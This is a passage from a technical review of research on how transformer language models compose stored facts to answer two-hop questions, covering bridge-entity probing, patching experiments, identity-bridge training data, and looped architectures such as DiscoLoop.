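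The model needs only 78,000 items, not the full 80,000, to answer every training example, because only ID triples serve as second hops in training. The other 2,000 would be upper-layer copies of the OOD triples, which the model needs for the questions it fails.

Suppose (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) is an OOD fact. The model sees it in training only as a single triple, which the lower layers can complete alone. Once they do, there is almost no error left to correct. A second copy of the fact in the upper layers wouldn't improve any training prediction, and weight decay would penalise the extra weights. The copy would only become useful after training, in a test question such as (Imagine, performer, spouse).

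The same kind of transformer does generalize to OOD facts on the comparison task, which supports this explanation. To compare the ages of Lennon and McCartney, the model looks up both ages in its lower layers, each at that person's own position, and compares them in its upper layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. The model fails on OOD facts only when it has to look them up in its upper layers.

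### A bridge entity that the model can't yet use

Ye and colleagues patched states between questions that share neither the starting entity nor the relations, to test what the state at the first relation's position represents as well as whether it affects the answer. Suppose the model is answering (Purple Rain, performer, birthplace), where the performer is Prince and the answer is Minneapolis. The experimenter replaces the state at "performer" with the one from (Imagine, performer, spouse). (For simplicity, both questions here start with the same relation.) If the state represents John Lennon, the answer should become Liverpool, his birthplace. If it already holds the answer to the question about Imagine, the output might be Yoko Ono.

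While the model was still memorising its training data, these swaps almost never worked at any layer or position. Once it could answer unseen questions, the swaps worked mainly at the first relation's position in the middle layers.

Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge entity much earlier. The table shows how often this worked from the layer-5 state in each phase of training. They either applied the logit lens directly to the state or inserted the state into a random question, ran the remaining layers and decoded the result.

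| First-hop fact and method | Memorising | Answers unseen ID-ID questions | Also answers OOD-ID questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, direct | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| OOD, direct | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| ID, after remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OOD, after remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In the memorising phase, the bridge entity is decodable for 92.1% of ID facts, but the model can answer almost no unseen two-hop questions. In the middle phase, the model fails on questions with an OOD first hop, even though the bridge is decodable after the remaining layers in 98.6% of cases. Ye and colleagues conclude that ID and OOD facts don't differ in decodability at this stage. Decoding after the remaining layers supports this conclusion better than the direct method, which shows a gap of 98.8% against 81.3%.

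The bridge is decodable so early because a hidden state can't depend on later tokens. The state at "performer" is therefore identical in (Imagine, performer, ?) and (Imagine, performer, spouse), and training on the single triple is enough to make it decodable as John Lennon. So we should expect a decodable bridge even in a model that can't compose facts at all.

The model can also use a bridge entity that isn't decodable. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a model on only the OOD triples and the two-hop examples, without the ID triples as single facts. Early in training, the model could complete some of the missing ID triples, which means it represented those bridge entities in a form it could output. It later lost much of this ability, while its accuracy on unseen ID-ID questions kept rising.

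### One entity, many hidden states

The consistency of the bridge's hidden states might explain when a model can use the bridge, if decodability doesn't. Many songs lead to John Lennon, and each can produce a somewhat different hidden state at the position of "performer". Ye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these states. In the memorising phase, the states for one entity are scattered. Those from ID facts then converge on a common direction as accuracy on unseen ID-ID questions rises. States from OOD facts converge on the same direction later, as the model begins to answer questions with an OOD first hop.

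This explains why an OOD fact can work in the first hop but not in the second. If the performer triple is OOD, the state it produces eventually resembles the John Lennon state that ID triples produce, which the upper layers can already use. This resemblance doesn't help when the OOD fact is in the second hop, because the upper layers have to supply the fact itself.

Ye and colleagues call the success with OOD first hops illusory because it is a by-product of training on the ID triples. That seems too harsh, since the model does reach correct answers to new combinations through the bridge entity, although it needs many ID triples to do so.

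But consistent states aren't sufficient. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and on three-hop questions, the states converged early in training, before accuracy rose, so the model still had to learn the later steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the importance of consistency by replacing the bridge state in a two-hop training question with one for the same entity from a different single fact. For example, they used "Jealous Guy" instead of "Imagine" to produce the Lennon state, so the answer should still be Yoko Ono. Early in training, the replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly. Replacements from ID facts began to work as accuracy on unseen ID-ID questions rose. Replacements from OOD facts began to work later, as the model began to handle OOD first hops. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring that position.

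### What the upper layers learn from single facts

The storage argument assumes that single triples train only the lower layers. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their own eight-layer model by blocking attention in three layers at a time. For a single triple such as (John Lennon, spouse, ?), they stopped the "spouse" position from attending to the "John Lennon" position. Accuracy fell a lot when they did this in the lower layers but changed little when they did it in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation's position from attending to the first's. This had almost no effect in the lower layers but brought accuracy close to zero in layers 6 to 8.

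By layer 5, the model has usually resolved the answer to a single triple. The state at "spouse" already represents Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only need to turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues found that one linear transformation reproduces the effect of these upper layers almost perfectly for single triples, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

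They describe the upper layers as having learned to map finished answers to output instead of reasoning from the bridge entity. This is a little too broad, because the same layers do reason from the bridge entity when the second fact is in-distribution. The failure seems to be specific to each fact. When Ye and colleagues kept certain triples out of the second-hop position in training, the model failed on those triples and did as well as before on the rest.

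To test their diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues taught the upper layers the missing facts directly. They started with a model that had trained for 3.5 million steps and could use OOD facts in the first hop. From its two-hop training examples, they collected the layer-5 states for each entity when it was the bridge and for each relation when it came second. For every OOD triple, they then fed the matching pair of states into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the tail. In our example, the input would be the states for Lennon and "spouse", and the target would be Yoko Ono. They alternated this with ordinary training of the whole model so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned.

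Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question with an OOD second hop. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original run. The improvement is good evidence that the fault is in the upper layers, but weaker evidence that the model can compose facts given to it only as triples. No OOD fact appeared in a two-hop question, but the pair of states is almost the same as the input the upper layers receive during such a question.

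A cruder version shows that the form of the facts matters too. After each round of standard training, Zhang and colleagues fed the ordinary input embeddings of all the single triples into the upper four layers. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on questions with an ID first hop and an OOD second hop, but only about 4% when both hops were OOD. On questions with an OOD first hop and an ID second hop, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%. The upper layers had learned the facts, but the extra training had apparently disrupted how the states for OOD first hops come to match those for ID ones.

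### Pretrained models: a bridge that arrives too late

Researchers don't know exactly which facts were combined in a pretrained model's training data, so they can't sort its facts into ID and OOD. They can instead compare questions the model answers correctly with questions it gets wrong even though it can recall both facts.

Biran and colleagues did this for six models using Patchscopes. This method inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. The model then describes what the inserted state represents. This can reveal entities in early layers that the logit lens misses. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that the model could still answer when either the starting entity or the first relation was left out.

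They looked for the bridge at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared, counting only cases where Patchscopes found it.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question answered wrongly | Answer, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
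| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appears before the answer on average, as in the small transformers. Biran and colleagues report that the bridge tends to form later when the model fails. They suggest that the second lookup then happens in layers that don't hold the necessary fact. The delay is clear in Llama 3 8B but small in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge appears slightly earlier in the failed cases.

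Llama 3 8B shows another sign of bad timing. Biran and colleagues combined several methods to estimate when important information first passes from the end of "Imagine" to the end of the question. This happens at layer 10.2 on average when the model answers correctly, after the bridge has formed, but at layer 7.5 when it fails, well before the bridge appears at layer 11.9. Llama 2 13B does not show this pattern.

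### What back-patching can show

If the upper layers lack the second fact, sending the computation back to the lower layers might help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They record a hidden state at one layer, run the same question again, and insert the state at the same token position in an earlier layer. This gives the model more layers to finish in, including lower layers that may hold the fact.

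Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the patched position. In the Llama models, patching at the last token recovered slightly more questions than patching at the end of "Imagine", which suggests that these models often fail at the second step. In the Pythia models, patching at the end of "Imagine" recovered more.

These percentages are upper limits on what the method could achieve in practice. A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Some of those patches might produce the answer just by disturbing the model. A stricter test would choose one pair of layers using some questions and apply it to others. It would also help to know how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer of the right type, such as another musician's spouse.

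Even a strict back-patching test wouldn't show whether the second step fails because the bridge entity forms too late or because the upper layers never stored the second fact. Back-patching would help in both cases, since it gives the model more layers to work with after the bridge entity forms and access to the copy of the fact in the lower layers. In the small transformers, timing isn't the problem, because the bridge entity is in place by layer 5 for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts.

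### When the answer appears before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, report that, especially in longer questions, the answer can appear in an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which shouldn't happen if the model composes facts in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions of two to four hops for which the model got both the full question and each of its single facts right. Like Biran and colleagues, they looked for the first bridge entity at the end of the starting entity's name and for the answer at the end of the question.

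| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge → answer (average layer) | Llama 3: first bridge → answer (average layer) | Llama 3: questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 → 8.4 | 4.6 → 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 3.6 → 5.1 | 4.1 → 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.4 → 9.5 | 5.6 → 4.2 | 69.8% |

The last column counts only questions for which Patchscopes found both entities. On average, the answer comes before the first bridge only in Llama 3's four-hop questions, so Liu and colleagues say that two-hop questions show no inversion. However, the order is reversed in 37.2% of individual two-hop questions.

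Some of these early answers may be noise. Patchscopes can produce common names at random when given states from the lowest layers, and Liu and colleagues point out that countries and cities may match by coincidence. The measure uses the earliest match, so one chance match can make an entity appear several layers earlier. When they kept only the generated descriptions most similar to the question, the answer's lead in Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the filter.

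Liu and colleagues propose that models recall facts by two routes in parallel. The first goes through the bridge entities in order. In the second, the wording of the whole question triggers recall of likely answers at the last token, before the model has worked through the chain. Later attention layers then select an answer from what both routes supply. They interpret back-patching as strengthening the early recall of the answer rather than giving the model extra time for the second hop.

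To test whether the early signal affects the output, they replaced single hidden states with those from a run with noise added to the starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing those at the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing early states at the last few tokens did much less damage than replacing those at the starting entity. The output therefore depends less on the early signal in Llama 3, even though that model shows the clearest inversion. Its early answer may be real but mostly unused, much like the bridge entity that can be decoded from a model that is still memorising.

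### Two mechanisms in one model

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the same model can handle some tasks through a visible intermediate entity and others without one. They gave Llama 3 3B ten solved examples followed by a new input, and didn't name either relation because doing so might push the model towards working in steps. For example, a prompt might pair film titles with years, leaving the model to infer that each year is when the film's director was born.

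When the task was to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the logit lens clearly showed the English antonym in the middle layers. When the task was to give a director's birth year, it showed no trace of the director, even when the model answered correctly. Of all the examples the model got right, 82% showed either a strong sign of an intermediate result or almost none. Accuracy depended only weakly on how strong the sign was.

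Which mechanism the model used was related to the geometry of its embeddings. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that, when added to the input's embedding, gives a vector close to the one the model uses to output the answer. TransE represents relations in this way. The better such a vector worked for a task, the weaker the sign of a bridge entity (r² = 0.65), so the model may treat some two-step tasks as one relation. The correlation was weaker (r² = 0.30) when they used a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens.

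A model may have used the bridge entity even if no signal of it appears, since Ye and colleagues' transformer learned to use bridge entities that it couldn't output as names. In many tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick saw the intermediate result just as clearly when the final answer was wrong, so a visible signal doesn't guarantee success.

### Experiments that could decide between these accounts

Swapping hidden states can settle whether a pretrained model reached its answer through the bridge entity, but reading them can't. The experimenter could replace the Lennon state in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with the state for another performer. The model should then output that performer's spouse if it composes the two steps, but still output Yoko Ono if it recalls the answer directly from the wording. Running this test separately on questions where the answer appears in an earlier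 layer than the bridge entity would show whether this layer-order inversion reflects a different mechanism or just an unused signal.

Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a similar test by patching between tasks that share only their first step. They had the model translate one word's antonym into German and took the state in which the antonym was most visible. They then inserted that state while the model was translating another word's antonym into Spanish. This made the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym more likely, so the model was using the intermediate result. The effect was smaller in tasks that go from a product to its maker and then to the maker's headquarters or chief executive. In those tasks, the effect was larger for examples with a visible bridge than for those without, which supports the idea of two mechanisms.

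Another check would be to remove a fact from the model. If the model can no longer identify the performer of "Imagine" but still gives the performer's spouse, its answer probably didn't depend on the bridge. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after losing the first fact.

It is still unclear whether the model fails on some questions because the bridge entity forms too late or because the upper layers lack the second fact. An experimenter could take a hidden state that clearly represents Lennon from a question the model answers correctly and insert it into one it gets wrong, at the layer where that state normally appears. The model should then answer correctly if the delay was the problem, but still fail if the upper layers never stored Lennon's marriage.

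## Teaching the model that an entity as output is the same entity as input

In the running example, the model has to output John Lennon's name to complete (Imagine, performer, ?) and read it to complete (John Lennon, spouse, ?). A model that only learns to predict tails has no evidence that the output name and the input name refer to the same man. If an experimenter renamed him "entity 17" wherever he is a tail and "entity 912" wherever he is a head, the triples would be no harder to learn, but nobody could work out from them who is married to the performer of "Imagine".

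Lin and colleagues supply the missing evidence with training examples they call identity bridges. Each one uses a bridge entity alone as both input and target, so the model learns to output "John Lennon" when given "John Lennon". The rest of the training set consists of single triples, with no two-hop examples. Without the identity bridges, the models fail completely on two-hop questions, as other models do on OOD-OOD questions.

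The made-up graph has N starting entities, N answers and C × N bridge entities. Each starting entity has C first relations, which lead to C different bridges, and one second relation leads from every bridge to an answer. When C = 1, each starting entity has only one first relation, like a song that has a performer and nothing else. A standard GPT-2 trained with identity examples then answers nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy falls as C rises to 9.

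### Two versions of the same entity

When a transformer completes (Imagine, performer, ?), its final hidden state only has to match John Lennon's output vector better than any other entity's, which leaves much of the state's content unconstrained. To complete (John Lennon, spouse, ?), the model learns to get from Lennon's input embedding to Yoko Ono. Neither task trains the model to end the first triple in a state from which it could start the second.

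The GPT-2 in this study already uses the same table of vectors for input and output, so sharing vectors isn't enough to teach the model that an entity is the same in both roles. TransE avoids this problem because its first step is trained to approximate the bridge entity's own vector. A patching test in the revised paper shows that the transformer represents an entity differently as output than as input.

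This is another reason a bridge entity can be decodable but useless for the second hop. The logit lens detects the output form of "John Lennon", while the fact about his marriage is attached to the input form.

### A model that only adds

To explain why identity examples help, Lin and colleagues analyse a much simpler model for the case C = 1. Each input token has a row of scores, one for every possible output. The model adds the rows of all the tokens in the question and outputs the entity with the highest total. It has no learned attention and no layers between input and output, and it ignores word order.

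The table of rows, W, is the product of two smaller tables that the model learns, one of input vectors and one of output vectors. The numbers below are illustrative. The entity scores of 1, 2, 0.5 and 1 follow an example in the paper's proof.

| Input token | John Lennon | Paul McCartney | Yoko Ono | Linda McCartney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| John Lennon | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
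| performer | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| spouse | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The relation rows only select the type of answer. "Performer" raises the scores of both musicians, and "spouse" raises the scores of both wives. Lin and colleagues found the same division of labour in the trained model, where the entity rows do the work of picking out an individual. Adding the rows gives these totals:

| Query | John Lennon | Paul McCartney | Yoko Ono | Linda McCartney |
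|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Imagine, performer) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (John Lennon) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (John Lennon, spouse) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (Imagine, performer, spouse) | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The first three queries are training examples, and in each the right answer scores highest by at least 1. The last is the two-hop question. Yoko Ono scores highest there too because the row for "Imagine" gives her 0.5, although no training example connects her with the song.

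### Where the extra half point comes from

Gradient descent on this kind of model tends towards solutions that separate right from wrong answers with weights that are as small as possible. Because W is a product of two tables, keeping those tables small amounts to keeping the nuclear norm of W small. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and a low value favours low rank, meaning that the rows are combinations of a few shared patterns. Formally, the solution should

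minimise ½‖W‖²* subject to every right answer in training beating every wrong one by at least 1.

The effect is visible in the four numbers that link "Imagine" and John Lennon (as inputs) to John Lennon and Yoko Ono (as outputs). Training fixes three of them in this example. "Imagine" gives Lennon 1, Lennon gives himself 2 and Lennon gives Ono 1. The fourth, from "Imagine" to Ono, is free. For a 2 × 2 table, the nuclear norm is

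√(sum of the squares + 2 × |determinant|)

The norm is √8, or about 2.83, if the free number is 0, and 3 if it is 1. It reaches its minimum of 2.5 when the free number is 0.5, because the row for "Imagine" is then exactly half the row for Lennon and the determinant is zero. The lowest-norm way to record that "Imagine" leads to Lennon is to make the song's row resemble his, which also links the song to his wife.

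Without the identity example, the number from Lennon to himself is also free. The norm is 2 whether both free numbers are 0 or 0.5, so nothing pushes the number from the song to Ono above 0. In the symmetrical solution that Lin and colleagues analyse, the two relation rows also cancel out in a two-hop question. The song's higher number for Lennon then decides the answer, and the model names Lennon, the performer, as the performer's spouse.

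### The two theorems

Lin and colleagues prove that with identity examples, the right answer scores highest for every two-hop question, and that without them, it never does. Both theorems concern the additive model with C = 1, in which songs, performers and spouses correspond one to one. The paper's revised version states them for large N.

The theorems describe the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it. Existing proofs show only that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, and that point may not be the best solution. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the close match between the score tables they calculated and the ones their model learned.

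In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues' proof also assumes that the scores in each input token's row of the best solution add up to zero, that the solution satisfies the usual first-order conditions, and that its values neither shrink to zero nor grow without bound as N grows. It further assumes that each starting entity gives its own answer a positive bonus, the 0.5 in the table. That bonus is what ranks Yoko Ono above Linda McCartney, so this version assumes an important part of what it sets out to explain. It then proves that Ono also ranks above Lennon. The assumption of a positive bonus is reasonable, since the calculation above gives a lower norm at 0.5 than at 0, but it makes the first theorem less of an independent result than it looks.

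The second theorem has a different gap. In the same version, the proof allows solutions in which Ono scores higher than other spouses for "Imagine", because their objective value is no higher than the others'. The theorem rules out a right answer only because Lennon scores higher still. In the trained model's table, however, the spouses score almost equally.

### An independent proof that identity examples are necessary

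Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a two-hop question as an analogy. If a model learns that chairs are for resting, that sofas are for resting and that sofas are furniture, it may conclude that chairs are furniture, because training has given "chair" and "sofa" similar internal features. In the two-hop question, "Imagine" corresponds to chairs, John Lennon as input to sofas, John Lennon as output to resting, and Yoko Ono to furniture. The fact that sofas are for resting then corresponds to the identity example, "John Lennon is John Lennon".

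Their model has one attention layer followed by a linear layer. They prove that with identity examples, gradient descent reaches a point where the model answers every two-hop question correctly. Without them, the model still learns all the single facts, but its two-hop accuracy stays at chance (1/N).

| | Lin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the proof | adds one row per token | one attention layer and a linear layer |
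| Identity example | the entity alone | the entity with a relation symbol of its own |
| Two-hop question | starting entity and both relations | starting entity and second relation |
| What the proof covers | the solution with the smallest nuclear norm | gradient descent over a limited number of steps |
| Result without identity examples | the right answer never scores highest | chance accuracy |

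Unlike the first proof, the second follows the training process, but it needs a rather special one. The input vectors start out random and at right angles to each other, and the attention layer trains before the linear layer. The proof also requires very wide vectors, small initial weights, a small learning rate, and first-hop and identity examples that appear several times as often as second-hop facts.

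Experiments without the layer-by-layer training gave similar results. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of the two-hop questions correctly with identity examples and none without them, while a one-layer transformer scored 100% with them and 1.7% without. Xu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the model's features for a starting entity and for its bridge, which in GPT-2 was 0.96 with identity examples and 0.02 without.

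"Necessary" applies only to this setting. In the proof, the output "John Lennon" is a numbered label with no connection to the input vector for John Lennon, so something in the data has to connect them. Identity examples can do this, and so can two-hop training examples. The transformers that grokked ID-ID questions had no identity examples, and neither did Venuto and Venuto's model, which used placeholder triples. Shi's extra training term, which matches descriptions to names, serves the same purpose more directly.

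The order of training also matters. GPT-2 completed every analogy when Xu and colleagues taught it the resemblance between two entities before the further attribute, but only 0.7% when one half of the resemblance came last. The experiment used ordinary analogies rather than two-hop questions, but it suggests that identity examples may come too late for a model that already knows its triples. The effect was weaker in three pretrained models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, which completed between 33% and 53% of the analogies in the unfavourable order and between 72% and 86% in the others.

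### Does this count as two-step reasoning?

Lin and colleagues interpret the solution as a direct association from head to answer rather than a two-step inference. This is hard to dispute for the additive model, because it has no place to store an intermediate result and gives the same scores to (Imagine, spouse, performer) as to (Imagine, performer, spouse).

The additive model doesn't even need the first relation. In the illustrative table, the query (Imagine, spouse) gives Yoko Ono 1.5, Linda McCartney 1 and Lennon 0, so the model answers with the singer's wife when asked for the spouse of a song. Xu and colleagues' two-hop test consists entirely of questions in this form. Biran and colleagues treated answers that a model still gives without the first relation as shortcuts, so none of the additive model's successes would count by their rule.

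GPT-2 has layers that could perform a second step, so the argument doesn't necessarily apply to it. But its accuracy falls as C rises, as the additive model's does, which suggests that it relies on much the same association.

Still, the model does more than "shortcut" suggests, since no training text mentions the song and the wife together. It derives the association from the two facts and the identity example, and would have no basis for it without all three. Xu and colleagues' favourable training order also shows that an attribute learned later for one entity can spread to another that already resembles it, which couldn't happen with a fixed list of memorised pairs. It seems fair to call this inference, though it relies on resemblance. The Rutgers and Princeton example works the same way.

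Resemblance is a poor substitute for composition once an entity has several relations. Suppose that "Imagine" also has a producer and a designer, each with a spouse. The song's row now has to resemble three people, so it gives their spouses about equally high scores. The row for "performer" can't break the tie, because it adds the same scores whatever the song is, and each spouse is the right answer about equally often over all the songs. The additive model therefore has to guess, and will be right about 1/C of the time, where C is the number of first relations. That is 50% with two first relations and 11% with nine. In the random graphs of Wang, Yue and colleagues, where 20 triples lead out of every entity, it would be 5%.

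### Smaller initial weights

A model with accuracy above 1/C must be using the first relation to choose among the candidates. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-2 exceeds 1/C when trained from smaller random weights. Its accuracy also declines as C grows, but more slowly than the standard model's.

Standard GPT-2 draws its initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The alternative is to use a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the weight matrix and γ is greater than 0.5. With d = 768 and γ = 0.8, this is about 0.005. Smaller initial weights strengthen the bias toward low-rank solutions. Weight decay has a similar effect and also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

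Both changes bring the hidden state after (Imagine, performer) closer to the state for John Lennon. If the two states match, the model can do anything with the performer of "Imagine" that it has learned to do with Lennon as an input. That would be full composition, because the state depends on the relation as well as the song, so it could represent Lennon after "performer" and someone else after "producer".

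The order of events during training fits this account. With C = 2 and small initial weights, the model first learned the single facts and the direct association from starting entities to answers. Its two-hop accuracy was still poor at that stage and rose later, as the hidden states aligned.

The evidence for the alignment itself is weaker. It consists mainly of two-dimensional t-SNE plots of hidden states, with six examples for each setting, and t-SNE can distort distances. Swapping bridge states between questions would be a better test.

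### The same association in large language models

Lin and colleagues also looked for the direct association in eight pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Llama families. They fine-tuned the models on single facts from the dataset of Yang and colleagues and tested them on two-hop questions whose bridge entities had not appeared in any two-hop training example. One question was where the author of the novel *Think of a Number* was born. The author, John Verdon, was born in New York City, but models that had to answer immediately gave cities such as Binghamton, Rochester and London.

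To test for a direct link, Lin and colleagues left out the author and gave the models prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of". After fine-tuning, the right city was more probable, mainly for two-hop questions the models answered correctly. The increase was slight for questions they still got wrong. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models also depend on strengthening the link from the head entity to the answer.

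These prompts can't separate the two explanations, though. A novel has no birthplace, so a model may well read the sentence as being about the novel's author, find John Verdon and then recall his birthplace. The right city would then become more probable even though the model took both steps. Fine-tuning on birthplaces could also make the cities in the training data more probable for any novel. Comparing each novel's right city with the birthplaces of other authors in the training data would rule that out.

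Adding identity examples made little difference to these models. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues call the gain in accuracy "not significant". They argue that pretraining already provides the identity bridge, because ordinary text constantly repeats names and a model learns to restate what it has read. If so, a mismatch between input and output forms can't be the main reason large models fail on two-hop questions about familiar entities.

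## Using the same layers for both steps

In a standard transformer, training on a single triple stores the fact in the lower layers, where an OOD second hop can't use it. A looped transformer applies the same layers more than once in a single pass. If its first loop retrieves John Lennon from "Imagine" and "performer", its second loop can look up his spouse with the same weights that store (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) from training on that single triple.

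When the same layers handle both hops, one copy of each fact is enough. The model has that copy even for OOD triples, because it needs the copy to complete them as single triples.

Wang, Yue and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers of their eight-layer transformer share weights with the first four. With φ = 12.6, or about 479,000 two-hop examples, the model began to answer OOD-OOD questions, which the standard version did not do at any φ. It learned them much more slowly than ID-ID questions.

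### Plain loops on a single graph

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli and colleagues repeated the test with less two-hop data (φ = 7.2). Their model has four layers, which it applies one, two, four or eight times. With one pass, it never learned to answer OOD-OOD questions. With two passes, it took about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to converge. With four, it took about 2,000 epochs and less computing time overall. An eight-layer transformer with separate weights does as much computation as the two-pass model, but its accuracy stayed at zero, so the benefit comes from sharing the weights rather than from the extra computation.

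Zhang and colleagues used the same graph size and φ, and made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. They also tried a Llama-style model and a dataset of English sentences built from Wikidata5M, a large extract of Wikidata. The table gives the looped models' accuracy.

| Model and data | ID-ID | OOD-ID | ID-OOD | OOD-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
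| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata5M | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata5M | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

An appendix to the same paper lists the shared model's OOD-OOD accuracy as only 60%, perhaps because it describes a different run. Deeper looped models did better on OOD-OOD questions than one with only four layers in total, which reached about 10%.

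The Wikidata5M result is encouraging but comes from an unusually dense part of the graph. Zhang and colleagues took the 100 best-connected people and their neighbours, which gave about 16,000 triples and enough chains for φ = 7.2. For each pair of relations, they capped the share of any single answer at 20%, so guessing a common answer can't explain the model's 66% accuracy. They report no results for an unlooped model on this dataset, so the table doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from looping.

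### Sharing also changes the form of the bridge

Looping helps only if the second loop can use the first loop's output. The shared layers learned about Lennon's marriage from his input embedding, but in a two-hop question the second loop receives a hidden state instead.

Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge state at the end of the first four layers with the bridge entity's embedding. The cosine similarity was 0.68 in the looped model and 0.35 in the standard one. They also compared the bridge state after one more layer with the state that the entity's own name produces after layer 1. That similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard one. The second comparison is less informative because layers 1 and 5 of a standard model have different weights, so there is no reason to expect them to produce similar states.

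In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the weights separate but trained the lower and upper halves of the model, one at a time, on the embeddings of all the single triples, so that both halves held every fact. Accuracy was high on questions with only the second hop OOD, but just 15% when both hops were OOD. A second copy of the facts is therefore not enough by itself, and shared weights seem to help partly by making hidden states more like inputs.

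Causal evidence also indicates that later loops use the bridge. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined models that Kohli and colleagues had trained on longer chains. The bridge entities became decodable in the order of the chain. Replacing the part of a hidden state that encodes one bridge entity redirected the later entities and the final answer. When the replacement came from a different question that reached the same entity, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

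However, a loop doesn't have to correspond to one hop. One of these models, trained with a varying number of loops, exceeded 80% accuracy on six-hop questions after only two loops. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) likewise found that a shared block's computation depends on the hidden state that enters it, so the same weights can perform different computations in each loop.

### A bridge that the second loop can't read

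Plain loops do much worse when a whole set of entities never serves as a bridge in training. Fu and colleagues tested this with their two separate graphs of 5,000 triples each, taking all 10,000 two-hop examples from the first graph. After 3,000 epochs, a plain loop answered 71.1% of unseen questions about the first graph and 8.3% of questions about the second.

For both graphs, the first loop gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 at the position of the first relation. But the cosine similarity between the state at that position and the entity's embedding was only 0.33 for the first graph and 0.27 for the second.

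To test whether this mismatch caused the errors, Fu and colleagues mixed the state between the loops with the embedding of the entity that it predicted, without retraining the model. With 10% of the embedding in the mix, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With about half, accuracy approached 100% on both graphs.

So the model had stored the second fact where the second loop could access it, but failed because the first loop's output represented the bridge in a form the second loop could not use as input. Identity examples in the training data address the same mismatch.

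### How DiscoLoop feeds the bridge back

Fu and colleagues built this correction into an architecture called DiscoLoop, which applies it at every position:

1. The first loop processes the question. At "performer", the resulting hidden state predicts John Lennon.
2. The output layer turns each hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The model averages the input embeddings of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities. If Lennon has probability 0.9 and Paul McCartney 0.1, the average is 0.9 times Lennon's embedding plus 0.1 times McCartney's.
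4. The model rescales this average and adds it to the hidden state.
5. The second loop runs the same layers on the sum.

In symbols, the state h becomes

h + α · RMSNorm(Σ_v p_v(h) W_v)

where p_v(h) is the probability of token v, W_v is its embedding, RMSNorm does the rescaling and α sets how strongly the model adds the result. The weighted average makes the step differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust it. The hidden state also stays in the sum, so the second loop keeps any information that the embedding lacks.

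Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on both graphs in the two-graph task, with most of the improvement coming around epoch 500. On simple English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the second graph, where the plain loop failed. On three-hop questions with three loops, DiscoLoop reached roughly 65% and the plain loop stayed near zero.

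Fu and colleagues also read the model's answer after the first loop. Early in training, one loop was enough to answer the two-hop training questions, so the model had memorised them. That ability collapsed just as accuracy on unseen questions jumped, because the second loop was now performing the second hop.

### Baton and its three conditions

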